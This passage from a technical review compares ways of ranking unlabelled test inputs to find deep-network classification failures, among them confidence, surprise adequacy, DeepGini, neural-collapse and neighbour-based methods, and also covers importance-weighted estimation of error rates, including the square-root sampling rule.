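A predicted region rarely matches the true one exactly, so they measured failure by the quality of the match, which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. On 2,186 test images, the match tended to be worse where surprise was higher. The rank correlation between LSA and the quality of the match ranged from −0.50 for lanes to −0.72 for the road surface. The exception was the area outside the road, which has no consistent appearance, at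 −0.21. The most surprising images showed complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road.

Kim and colleagues then simulated skipping the least surprising half of the images and accepting the network's output for them. For vehicles, lanes and road markings, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had a match below 0.5. Stricter thresholds raised this share. The 5% is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for all images. If that were 6%, skipping images at random would have been almost as safe. The study also did not compare surprise with the network's own confidence.

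### Simple scores against surprise

Weiss and Tonella made both of the missing comparisons. They tested 39 ranking methods on four data sets, and trained 100 networks for each data set to average out the luck of training. These are some of their APFD values on ordinary test data:

| Score | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
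| DeepGini | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.97 | 0.84 | not tested | 0.60 |
| DSA | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| MDSA | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| LSA | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

DeepGini was no better than confidence, and Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference among the scores computed from a single softmax output. Raw surprise often did better than surprise coverage, but every surprise score did worse than confidence on all four data sets. On the colour photographs, LSA was no better than a random order. Most neuron coverage methods did about as well as a random order or worse.

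Weiss and Tonella also replaced the adversarial images that Feng and colleagues had mixed into the pool with corrupted inputs, such as blurred images and reviews with typing errors. They argue that adversarial images favour output scores, because an attack typically makes the smallest change that alters the prediction and so leaves another class with a high probability, which an output score easily detects. With corrupted inputs, DeepGini's APFD on the digits fell to 0.88, from 0.99 in the original study's adversarial mix. It still beat DSA, at 0.70, but Monte Carlo dropout did best of the scores in the table, at 0.91.

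Testers often want failures so that they can retrain the network on them. The choice of score mattered much less for retraining, although Feng and colleagues reported a large advantage for DeepGini. After retraining on the top tenth of a set of adversarial images, average accuracy on other adversarial images was 0.96 with DeepGini and at most 0.85 with coverage methods. In Weiss and Tonella's comparison, retraining on inputs ranked highly by the scores in the table improved accuracy more than retraining on random inputs, but by at most 0.3 percentage points on ordinary data and about 1.5 points on corrupted data. At Hyundai, adding 1,675 highly surprising images improved the match for vehicle bodies from 0.383 to 0.433, while adding the same number of random images improved it to 0.425.

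### The 2026 benchmarks

Newer methods try to outperform confidence scores by using more information about the network, such as its training history. Developers often save copies of a network during training, called *checkpoints*. If the prediction for an input kept changing from one checkpoint to the next, the network may never have learned that input well. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rank inputs by this instability.

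*Neural collapse* is a pattern that many classifiers show late in training. The activation traces of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out evenly. Liu and colleagues measure how evenly the classes are spread in each checkpoint, and use this to pick 30 checkpoints that represent different stages of the collapse. For each input, they compare the class probabilities from each selected checkpoint with those from the final network. If the final network gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and a checkpoint gives both 0.5, the difference is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. They average these differences over the checkpoints, put the average and 1 − margin on a common scale, and add the two.

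They tested the method on five image and two text data sets, with two networks for each, against 12 baselines that included random order. The averages over the 14 networks are:

| Ranking | RAUC, whole pool | RAUC, first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse method | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Confidence | 0.883 | 0.649 |
| DeepGini | 0.883 | 0.647 |
| DSA | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| LSA | 0.799 | 0.572 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.709 | 0.306 |
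| Random | 0.556 | 0.165 |

Liu and colleagues report gains of 1.5–16.6% over the whole pool and 4.9–20.6% in the first 500 labels. Compared with plain confidence, their method's average gains are about 3% and 8%. Most of this improvement comes from the four text networks, where the gains are 7% and 22%, compared with 1.4% and 4% on the ten image networks. The choice of checkpoints also matters. Without it and the margin, instability averaged 0.885, about the same as confidence.

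Over the whole pool, DSA performs about as well as confidence, and slightly better on six of the 14 networks. In the first 500 labels, it does better on only one. LSA does worse than confidence on all 14 by both measures.

The method suits developers who have kept their checkpoints, but a hospital that buys a finished network would have to ask the supplier for them. The method is also slower. For the two slowest networks, choosing checkpoints and scoring the pool took about 9 and 10 minutes, compared with less than 20 seconds for the output scores.

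Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, instead score each new input using the training inputs whose activations are closest to its own. The score combines how strongly these neighbours support another class with how rare the input is within its predicted class. They tested it on six data sets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. It had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 settings, and its average gain over confidence was 5.8%.

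On ordinary data, however, the gain was smaller. Average APFD was 0.854 with confidence and 0.877 with the new method. The figures were 0.754 and 0.769 on corrupted data, and 0.657 and 0.724 on adversarial data, where the difference was largest. On the adversarial versions of three image sets, confidence was no better than a random order, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues had found. This may be because some attacks keep altering an image after the prediction has changed, until the network is confident in the wrong class. Confidence can therefore look excellent or useless on an adversarial test, depending on the attack.

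No other existing method in this benchmark had a better average rank than margin and entropy, though several needed far more computation. The results for surprise were close to 0.5 in most settings, but Li and colleagues had first converted the scores to surprise coverage, so this isn't evidence against raw surprise. Surprise coverage with 1,000 intervals can meaningfully order at most 1,000 inputs, and the pools held between 5,000 and 70,000.

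### Why confidence is hard to beat

The expected number of failures among n labelled inputs is the sum of their individual chances of failure, so the best possible list is the n inputs with the highest chances. A score therefore only has to rank the inputs correctly and doesn't have to be calibrated. In the earlier calibration example, the network's confidence was higher than its accuracy in both groups, but the low-confidence inputs still failed ten times as often as the others (30% against 3%).

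Training helps produce this order because it rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability, so the network learns to split probability between classes that look alike. On new data that resemble the training data, many failures occur on inputs from these similar classes. Experiments by Li and colleagues in 2026 support this explanation. When they varied the balance between competition from other classes and rarity, competition supplied most of the useful information. Their default setting gives rarity a weight of only 0.2.

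LSA measures only how rare an input's activation trace is. Suppose a handwritten 4 closely resembles a 9, and the network classifies it as a 9. The 4's activation trace may lie among those of many real 9s, so its LSA would be low even if the network gave 4 and 9 almost equal probability. DSA also accounts for distance to other classes, which may be why it did better than LSA on all four of Weiss and Tonella's data sets.

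LSA probably does poorly in part because of how it estimates density. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even thousands of training traces leave most of the space empty, which makes the estimate unreliable. MDSA also measures rarity but estimates it more simply, and in Weiss and Tonella's experiments it beat LSA on every data set, by as much as 0.10 on the film reviews. The size of this improvement suggests that rarity does carry some information about failures.

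### What the results depend on

The gap between surprise and confidence varies widely between studies. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, DSA trailed confidence by 0.10 in Weiss and Tonella's table. In the neural collapse paper by Liu and colleagues, the two were within 0.002 of each other on the same data set for both networks. Weiss and Tonella's networks were much less accurate, at about 69%, than those of Liu and colleagues, at 89% and 96%. The architectures and the programs for computing DSA also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

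A poor result for LSA or DSA may also reflect a poor choice of layer. The layer strongly affected LSA in Kim and colleagues' 2018 experiments, and none of the four later comparisons with output scores measured how it affects the number of ordinary failures found. Confidence doesn't require choosing a layer, which is a practical reason for testers to prefer it.

Monte Carlo dropout is also inconsistent. It performed about as well as confidence in Weiss and Tonella's tests on images of digits and clothing, but in the neural collapse paper it was worse than random ordering at ranking failures on three of the four networks for the data sets with 100 or 200 classes.

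A score is most useful for finding failures when the model is accurate and failures are rare. Liu and colleagues' larger network for clothing images failed on 9.8% of its inputs, so 100 random labels would have revealed about ten failures. When they ranked the inputs by confidence, the RAUC for the first 500 labels was 0.557. The pool held more than 500 failures, so a perfect ranking would have revealed one with every label, and 0.557 means that roughly 56 of every 100 early labels did so, more than five times as many as with random labels. One of their networks for a data set with 200 classes failed on 45% of its inputs. Ranking by confidence revealed about 90 failures per 100 labels there, which is only twice as many as random labels would have revealed.

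### Why a ranking gives no error rate

A ranking always selects the top n inputs, so the others have no chance of being labelled. In the ten-input example, two of the three labelled inputs are failures (67%), while the true error rate is 30%. The labels alone can't correct this difference, because the other seven inputs are unlabelled and the pool could contain anywhere from two to nine failures.

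In a large pool, these limits are too far apart to be much use. Suppose a tester labels the 200 most suspicious of 10,000 inputs and finds 45 failures. The error rate could be anything from 0.45%, if the network is right on all 9,800 remaining inputs, to 98.45%, if it is wrong on all of them. Kim and colleagues' simulation accepts the network's output for every skipped image, which corresponds to the lower limit. A tester could narrow the range by assuming that the network's confidence is well calibrated, but the estimate would then depend on the network's own output for the inputs nobody labeled.

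Repeating the ranking selects the same inputs every time, so it gives no measure of sampling error. To estimate the error rate without trusting the score, the tester has to select inputs partly at random and give every input that might fail a known, non-zero probability of selection.

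## Which failures do the scores miss?

Every score is based on an assumption about which inputs fail, and testers who rely on a score miss the failures that don't fit its assumption. Those who rank inputs by confidence assume that a network is unsure when it is wrong, and those who rank by surprise assume that it goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

### Confident errors

A confidence ranking misses the failures on which the network is as confident as when it is right. If the network gives nearly all the probability to the wrong class, the ranking places that input near the bottom, and the tester would reach it only after labelling almost the whole pool. General overconfidence need not cause this, because the ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

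Guerriero and colleagues suggest that confident errors can come from a biased training set or from *overfitting*, in which a network learns its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones. If most of the malignant scans in a training set came from one scanner, for example, the network might learn to recognise that scanner's images and confidently classify a benign scan from it as malignant. Guerriero and colleagues did not measure how many failures either cause produces.

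They did measure how closely failure follows each score. For three image sets, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of failure at each value of a score s:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s))),

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. A steep curve means that the score separates failures from correct predictions well, and a flat one means that it carries little information.

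For handwritten digits, failures were very unlikely at any confidence above 0.7. For CIFAR-100, the chance of failure stayed high even at high confidence. This is partly because the CIFAR-100 network fails on 29.5% of its inputs and the digit network on only 0.95%. The surprise scores also worked best on digits, where the chance of failure rose sharply above a DSA of about 0.9 and an LSA of about 300. For CIFAR-10, it rose much less steeply with DSA.

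A score can miss many failures and still be useful. On CIFAR-100, labeling 200 inputs chosen using confidence scores revealed 131 failures on average, compared with 57 when the inputs were chosen at random.

On the digit network, selecting inputs by confidence found more failures than selecting by any other score when budgets were small, but selecting by DSA found more with 400 or 800 labels. By then, confidence-based selection had already found most of the low-confidence failures, and the remaining ones had such high confidence that they were unlikely to be drawn. A tester who finds fewer and fewer failures this way could wrongly conclude that few are left in the pool.

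Changes in the data can also produce confident errors. A network sometimes gives an unfamiliar input almost the same internal representation as a familiar one, an effect called *feature collapse*, and the class probabilities then look normal. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, think this explains why confidence did poorly at separating corrupted photographs of clothing from ordinary ones. Confidence scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the surprise score DSA reached 0.85.

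Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately created confident errors. They used five image sets, with two networks for each. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best candidates, changed the contrast, brightness, blur and noise of real images until the network was wrong with a confidence above 0.95 (0.5 for CIFAR-100). The researchers then added these images to the test set and let each method select as many images as had been added, which was 10% of the original set.

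Ranking inputs by confidence or DeepGini found practically none of the added errors, while random selection found 9%. TestRank, the best of the eight methods, found 14%. It trains a separate model on already labeled inputs to predict failures.

For one of the digit networks, the original 10,000 images contained 113 failures, and ranking by confidence found 95% of them, about 107, with 1,000 labels. In the enlarged set, it found 11% of the 1,000 failures that the budget could have revealed, again about 107. These were old failures, and the ranking found none of the new ones.

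The result for DSA is harder to explain. On the same network, DSA had found 96% of the original failures, but in the enlarged set it found at most about 20 of them. Adding images can't change the DSA scores of the original images, because DSA compares each image only with the training data. The old failures could have dropped out only if new images outranked them, yet DSA selected just 9% of the new images. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added images changed the distances between test and training data, but this doesn't fit the definition of DSA. The program may contain a bug, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether surprise scores can find confident errors.

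### Failures that resemble the training data

LSA and DSA give a low score to any input whose activation trace lies close to training traces of the predicted class, even if the prediction is wrong. In the earlier two-neuron example, the training cats had traces at (0, 0) and (0, 3), and the nearest dog was at (5, 0). Suppose a new photograph of a dog has a trace at (0, 1) and the network predicts "cat". The nearest cat is 1 unit away, and that cat is 5 units from the nearest training dog, so the DSA is only 1/5, or 0.20. The photograph produces activations like those of an ordinary cat, so confidence is unlikely to reveal the mistake either.

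This can happen when two classes differ in a detail that the chosen layer does not represent. Guerriero and colleagues suggest it as one reason why surprise scores worked badly on some of their data, although they did not check how often such inputs occurred. These are the average numbers of failures they found on CIFAR-10 with 200 labels:

| Guide for the search | Network with 81% accuracy | Network with 94% accuracy |
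|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 37.9 | 12.6 |
| LSA | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| DSA | 98.3 | 16.8 |
| Confidence | 106.1 | 85.0 |

Both networks classified the same images, but the surprise score DSA was almost as good as confidence for the less accurate network and hardly better than choosing inputs at random for the more accurate one. Possibly the better network had learned to handle the unfamiliar images, and its remaining failures looked typical of the wrong class. A surprise score that worked on an older model may therefore not work on a new one, even with the same data.

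Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If a person labels a clear picture of a cat as "dog", the network's correct prediction counts as a failure. The network is probably confident and the picture unsurprising, so neither kind of score selects it. Such mistakes matter most for accurate networks. If the labeller is wrong on 1% of images, a digit-recognition network with a true error rate of 0.95% will appear to fail on about 1.9%.

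The tester can ask a second person to check every label that contradicts a confident prediction. This takes little work when such cases are rare, but it doesn't catch wrong labels that agree with the network.

Mislabelled training data can also hide real failures. Suppose a network has memorised a training photograph of a dog labelled "cat". The photograph's trace then counts as a cat trace, so a new photograph of a similar dog may get both the prediction "cat" and a low surprise score.

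### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Output scores reveal some failures that surprise scores miss, such as the handwritten 4 that looks like a 9. When the network is confidently wrong about an image unlike anything in the training data, only surprise scores reveal the failure.

Weiss and colleagues tested this with images made to be ambiguous. They call an input *truly ambiguous* if more than one class could be correct, whatever a particular network predicts. They trained an autoencoder on two classes at a time, such as the digits 3 and 8, and arranged its internal codes so that the two classes formed separate clusters. They then generated images from the codes between the clusters. Each image came with an estimated probability for each class.

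The researchers added 20,000 ambiguous images to the training data so that images of this kind would not be unfamiliar to the networks. They then measured how well 16 scores separated ordinary images from ambiguous ones and from three other kinds: adversarial, corrupted, and invalid images, which belong to none of the classes. For the digit classifiers, the invalid images were photographs of clothing. Some of the results for digits, averaged over four network designs, are:

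| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DSA | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Confidence was far better at detecting ambiguous images, while DSA and MDSA were better at detecting the other three kinds. LSA's result of 0.17 for ambiguous digits is well below chance, so these digits usually had lower surprise scores than ordinary ones. A tester who ranked by LSA would put them near the bottom.

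The experiment makes the contrast as large as possible, because the networks had trained on thousands of similar ambiguous images, which left surprise scores little chance of detecting new ones. It also tests only whether a score can detect a kind of image, and doesn't measure whether the network fails on those images.

The autoencoder's results depended heavily on the data. It recognised clothing given to a digit classifier almost perfectly, but scored 0.49 on digits given to a clothing classifier. An autoencoder trained on detailed clothing images can apparently rebuild simple digits well too.

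### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

Li and colleagues designed the method in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) to find failures on both ambiguous and atypical inputs. They illustrate the problem with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. A score based only on ambiguity is low for points far from both crescents, because one crescent is still clearly closer than the other. A score based only on atypicality is low for points near the boundary between the crescents, where the network often makes mistakes.

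Their method looks at how close an input's trace is to the training traces of each class. For class c, it finds the distance r_c from the input to its k-th nearest training trace in that class, where k is larger for larger classes. The estimated density of the class at that point is proportional to 1/r_c^d, where d is the number of neurons in the trace. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class. If the two classes have equally many training inputs, this is

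(r_predicted / r_competitor)^d.

The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class, so it grows in proportion to r_predicted^d.

Suppose a trace has only two neurons, and a network predicts "cat" for three photographs:

| Photograph | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Ambiguity | Atypicality, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 1 |
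| Animal between cat and dog | 1 | 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar object | 10 | 40 | 0.06 | 100 |

A typical cat gets about the same ambiguity score as an unfamiliar object, and about the same atypicality score as an animal that falls between classes. The method combines the two scores by taking the logarithm of each, rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 over the pool, and adding them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

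Li and colleagues compared the new method with 23 techniques from four groups: neuron coverage, surprise, output scores, and methods based on particular explanations of why networks fail. One of the 23 can't rank a whole pool, so they included it only in tests with a fixed budget. The new method had an average rank of 1.2 over the 18 settings, and the next best had 5.8.

It came second in the four settings that it did not win, each time to a different method. A form of neuron coverage won on the adversarial house numbers, with an APFD of 0.694 against 0.658, even though coverage did badly in most other settings. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks happened to activate rarely used neurons.

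Confidence scored only 0.503 on these images of house numbers. The new method's 0.658 may be nearer the maximum than it appears, because half of the inputs in the adversarial pools came from attacks. If nearly all the attacks succeeded, about half the pool would fail, and a perfect ranking would score only about 0.75.

The paper groups confidence with the measures of atypicality. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, in which confidence was best at finding ambiguous images and much weaker at finding unfamiliar ones. The labels "ambiguity" and "atypicality" therefore describe the two parts of the new method better than they describe the older scores.

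A combined score needs a sensible weight for each part. Li and colleagues chose theirs using labelled data held back from the training set. The default weights worked for most data sets, but for one with 100 classes and few training examples per class relative to the number of neurons, the same procedure gave atypicality a weight of only 0.01. The method also needs the training data and the activations of a hidden layer. Computing the combined score took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes, while confidence took less than a tenth of a second.

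Combining two scores can also reveal fewer failures than using either one alone. Guerriero and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct prediction by multiplying confidence by 1 minus the rescaled DSA. With 200 labels on the digit network, this combination found 11.9 failures on average, compared with 44.6 for confidence alone and 30.2 for DSA alone. On CIFAR-100 it found 109, more than DSA (78) but fewer than confidence (131).

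The digit result may come from how the product mixes the two scores. An input with confidence 0.99 and DSA 0.40 gets 0.59, as does one with confidence 0.62 and DSA 0.05. If confidence is the better guide, many confident and correct inputs can then be chosen for labelling in place of real failures. Guerriero and colleagues still favour the combination because its accuracy estimates are more stable.

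### Using the labels of nearby training inputs

A related method, DATIS, looks for predictions that the training data do not support. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* and report that it did significantly better than 15 other methods on eight combinations of data and network. DATIS finds the training inputs closest to a new input and uses their correct labels to calculate the support for each class, giving closer neighbours more weight. The score is the support for the strongest other class divided by the support for the predicted class. If an input has five equally distant neighbours, four cats and one dog, and the network predicts "dog", the score is 4, however confident the network is.

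DATIS can therefore reveal a confident error when nearby training inputs have a different label from the one predicted. It can't do so when the neighbours' labels match the wrong prediction, as with the dog whose trace lies among the cats. DATIS also relies directly on the training labels, so mistakes in them can make its scores wrong.

Evidence on how well DATIS works is mixed. *CAFD* (2026) and *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) both describe it as one of the most effective methods of its kind. In their 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues tested a version that only ranks the inputs and leaves out the second step, which removes inputs that are likely to reveal the same fault. This version did worse than plain confidence on five of the six ordinary data sets. On the sixth, a large set of encyclopedia articles, it was the best of all the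 methods, with an APFD of 0.957 against 0.907 for confidence.

### Many failures from one fault

The most suspicious inputs in a pool may be near-copies of each other. Suppose a digit network misreads sevens with a crossbar as twos, and is slightly unsure each time. Crossed sevens could fill the first 50 places in the ranking. The tester would then find 50 failures but learn about only one problem, and would miss others further down the list.

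This repetition matters most to a tester who wants to understand or repair the network, since every failure counts equally towards the error rate.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, measured how many different faults each selection method found. Nobody has a list of a network's true faults, so they grouped misclassified images by visual features and counted each cluster as one fault. For a small digit-recognition network with 84.5% accuracy, this gave 137 clusters.

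Their own method searches for a set of inputs that has a high average DeepGini score and is also diverse. To measure diversity, they use a separate image network to turn each picture into a list of features, and calculate

diversity = det(F Fᵀ),

where each row of F holds the features of one selected image and det is the determinant. This equals the squared volume of the shape that the feature vectors span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diversity is 1. Replacing the second with the more similar (0.8, 0.6) reduces it to 0.36, and with two identical images it is zero. A genetic algorithm tries many sets, because calculating the diversity of every possible set of 300 images would take far too long.

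With 300 labels, the small digit network gave these results:

| Selection method | Share of fault clusters found |
|---|---|
| Random | 25% |
| LSA | 40% |
| DSA | 40% |
| DeepGini | 44% |
| Confidence | 53% |
| DeepGD | 54% |

Aghababaeyan and colleagues highlight DeepGD's 10-point gain over DeepGini, but its advantage over plain confidence was only 1 to 4 points across all six networks with 300 labels. The measure may even favour DeepGD slightly, since DeepGD spreads its choices over image features and the clusters are also based on image features.

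The benefit was clearer for retraining. For each method, the researchers added its 300 selected images to the training data and tested the retrained networks on altered versions of the test images. On average, DeepGD's selections produced 38% of the improvement gained by adding the entire test set, compared with 31% for confidence and 30% for DeepGini.

Searching for diverse inputs takes computing time, which can grow quickly with the size of the task. *SETS A Simple yet Effective DNN Test Selection Approach* (2026) proposes a faster method because existing searches take so long on large data sets. Li and colleagues left SETS out of the 2026 comparison partly because its own running time rises sharply with the labelling budget.

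Another approach is to divide the pool into groups first. In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) group inputs by their features without using the network under test, so a tester can reuse the same groups for several models. To choose among possible groupings, they train a separate network to tell the groups apart, because they assume that good groups differ visibly in ways a network can learn.

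The evaluation of the maps used faults deliberately introduced into the models. Groups containing 9% of the inputs exposed the faults every time, while random selections of the same size did so 65% of the time. However, the groups were combined according to their ability to expose the faults. A tester with an unlabelled pool would first have to label some inputs to learn which groups to combine. The map can still help spread labels over different kinds of input, but a tester should not expect to expose the faults every time at the start.

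### Labels spent on inputs that are not failures

An input may also have a high score even though the network classifies it correctly. When Guerriero and colleagues used confidence to search the digit pool, the network had correctly classified about 155 of the 200 inputs they labeled, even though this was their most productive search.

Hu and colleagues tested an extreme case. They used their genetic algorithm to create images that a network classified correctly but with great uncertainty. For most of the image sets, this meant a confidence of at most 0.5 and a gap of at most 0.01 between the two most probable classes. They again added as many images as the budget allowed them to label. The table gives the failures found with a 10% budget, as a share of the most that the budget could have revealed, averaged over ten networks:

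| Method | Original images | With uncertain but correct images added |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14% | 13% |
| DSA | 61% | 16% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64% | 26% |
| DeepGini | 69% | 14% |
| Confidence | 70% | 9% |
| ATS | 67% | 39% |
| PRIMA | 55% | 30% |

Selecting images by confidence went from the best method to worse than random selection. Hu and colleagues had made the new images to have low confidence, so these images filled most of the top of the ranking and used up the labeling budget. A real pool is unlikely to contain so many of them, so we can't use these results to estimate how often confidence will fail.

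ATS and PRIMA did better. ATS chooses inputs with different patterns of class probabilities, so its choices don't all have the same kind of uncertainty. PRIMA makes many small changes to the input and the network and checks whether the prediction changes. An image can be close to a boundary and still get the same prediction after these changes. Because of these checks, PRIMA took between 3 and 66 minutes to rank a test set, compared with less than 5 seconds for confidence.

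Uncertain but correct images did more harm in retraining than confident errors did. Hu and colleagues retrained 80 networks on inputs selected from pools that contained uncertain but correct images, and 55 became less accurate. When the pools contained confident errors instead, 70 of 80 networks improved, although usually by less than with the original images.

Truly ambiguous inputs waste labelling effort in a different way, because they have no single correct label. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits. The networks classified only 53% of the ambiguous test images correctly, but the correct label was among the two most probable classes for 98%. The networks had identified both plausible digits, and which one counted as correct was nearly random, so more training data can't remove failures like these.

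Weiss and colleagues give the example of an ultrasound image that doesn't contain enough information to show whether a patient has cancer. If two specialists would label it differently, whether the network "fails" depends on which one the tester asks. The tester should decide how to treat such cases before labelling starts. With several specialists, one option is to record the share who disagree with the prediction instead of a pass or fail.

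True ambiguity seems to be rare in standard digit data. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 highest-entropy images in the 10,000-image MNIST test set and judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. Some of the rest were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that the network had not learned well. A tester therefore can't tell from high entropy alone whether the network needs more training or the image has no definite label. The researchers made these judgements themselves, and ambiguous cases could be far more common in medical scans.

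### Keeping some labels for random inputs

All these remedies depend on a score or a measure of similarity, so they can all miss the same failure. A tester can guard against this by choosing some inputs at random. In the method of Guerriero and colleagues, each draw after the first has a 20% chance of being made uniformly at random from the remaining inputs. This also helps the search move on when a promising area contains no more failures.

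With a budget of 200 labels, about 40 go to random inputs, which in the digit pool would include only 0.4 failures on average. If ten of the pool's 10,000 images are confident errors, 40 random inputs have about a 4% chance of including any of them. A small random share is therefore a poor way to search for rare confident errors, but it gives every input a chance of being selected. When the tester draws such an error, its low selection probability can give it a very large weight in the estimated error rate.

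## Why does choosing by score distort the error rate, and how is that corrected?

When a tester uses a score to choose inputs, the labelled inputs no longer resemble the pool. Suppose a score divides a pool of 10,000 inputs into two groups. The network fails on 1% of the 9,000 low-scored inputs and on 40% of the 1,000 high-scored ones. That makes 90 + 400 = 490 failures, so the error rate θ is 4.9%. The tester doesn't know these figures and can label only n = 200 inputs.

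If the tester labels 200 high-scored inputs, about 80 (40%) will be failures, which is 35 points above the true failure rate. Labelling more of these inputs hardly helps, because labelling all 1,000 would still give 40%. Statisticians call this error *selection bias*.

Suppose the tester instead labels 100 random inputs from each group. These contain about 1 low-scored failure and 40 high-scored ones, so the raw share is 20.5%, which is still far too high, but the tester can now correct it. Each low-scored label represents 90 inputs and each high-scored label represents 10, so the estimated number of failures is 1 × 90 + 40 × 10 = 490. The correction works because every input had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

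### Weighting failures by their chance of selection

Suppose the tester draws inputs one at a time, returns each to the pool before the next draw, and picks input i with probability pᵢ on every draw. The probabilities add up to 1 over the pool. The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, which Guerriero and colleagues use in DeepSample, divides each observed failure by its selection probability:

θ̂ = (1/(nN)) · Σ zᵢ/pᵢ,

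where the sum runs over the n draws. In simple random sampling every pᵢ is 1/N, and the formula reduces to the share of failures in the sample.

To see why the estimator is unbiased, consider a single draw. It selects input i with probability pᵢ and then contributes zᵢ/pᵢ, so its average contribution is

p₁ · (z₁/p₁) + … + p_N · (z_N/p_N) = z₁ + … + z_N = Nθ.

The selection probabilities cancel, so averaging over n draws and dividing by N gives θ. This holds as long as every failure has a selection probability above zero, even if the score predicts failures poorly.

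Inputs that the network classifies correctly could have no chance of being selected without harm, but the tester can't tell in advance which ones they are. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, therefore recommends giving every input some chance, to be safe. Rescaling LSA or DSA to run from 0 to 1 leaves the least surprising input with none.

The variance of the estimator is

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) · [(1/N²) · (sum of 1/pᵢ over all failures in the pool) − θ²].

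Only failures contribute to the sum, and those with the smallest selection probabilities contribute most. A score therefore harms the estimate most when it gives a failure almost no chance of being selected.

### Why proportional selection doesn't improve the estimate

Making each input's selection probability proportional to its chance of failure seems natural. Sampling in proportion to size, as survey statisticians often do, works very well when the quantity they want to estimate is itself proportional to size. In Laplace's problem, a commune with twice as many births has about twice as many inhabitants. If it is also twice as likely to be selected, dividing inhabitants by selection probability gives nearly the same number for every commune, so the estimate hardly varies.

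An input with a 1% chance of failure contributes either no failure or a whole one, never a hundredth of one. If it fails, its small selection probability gives it a large weight.

Let rᵢ be the chance of failure for input i, meaning the share of failures among inputs with the same score. The rᵢ add up to Nθ, so proportional selection sets pᵢ = rᵢ/(Nθ). On average, input i then adds

rᵢ · (1/pᵢ) = rᵢ · Nθ/rᵢ = Nθ

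to the sum in the variance formula. This is the same for every input, so the N inputs together add N²θ. Dividing by N² leaves θ, and the variance is

(θ − θ²)/n = θ(1 − θ)/n.

This equals the variance of simple random sampling. The result holds for any pool in which every rᵢ is above zero, even though the tester has a perfect score.

In the example, proportional and random selection both estimate the error rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but proportional selection finds about 66 failures and random selection about 10. A tester who also wants failures therefore gets more of them without losing precision. The extra failures don't improve the estimate because nearly all of them are in the high-scored group, which receives 163 of the 200 labels. The other 90% of the pool receives only 37.

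The estimates also scatter differently, because each high-scored failure adds 0.06 percentage points to the estimate and each low-scored one adds 2.45. About 69% of samples contain no low-scored failure and give an estimate of around 4.0%. Another 25% contain exactly one and give around 6.5%.

A similar problem arises when developers choose training examples. Imberg (2020) argues in *Optimal Sampling in Unbiased Active Learning* against the common belief that examples should be selected in proportion to uncertainty about their labels. On some data sets, selecting by uncertainty produced worse predictions than simple random sampling.

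### The square-root rule

The best probabilities minimise the sum of rᵢ/pᵢ over the pool while adding up to 1. Raising pᵢ slightly reduces input i's term at a rate of rᵢ/pᵢ². At the minimum, this rate must be the same for every input, since otherwise moving some probability from an input with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would reduce the sum. So pᵢ must be proportional to √rᵢ.

An input with a 40% chance of failure is then 6.3 times as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance, instead of 40 times:

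| Selection | Labels in the low-scored group | Failures found | Effect of one low-scored failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 180 | 10 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Proportional to r | 37 | 66 | 2.45 points | 1.5 points |
| Proportional to √r | 117 | 34 | 0.8 points | 1.0 point |

Simple random sampling would need about 440 labels to match the precision of the square-root rule with 200. But a tester who uses the square-root rule finds only about half as many failures as one who uses proportional selection.

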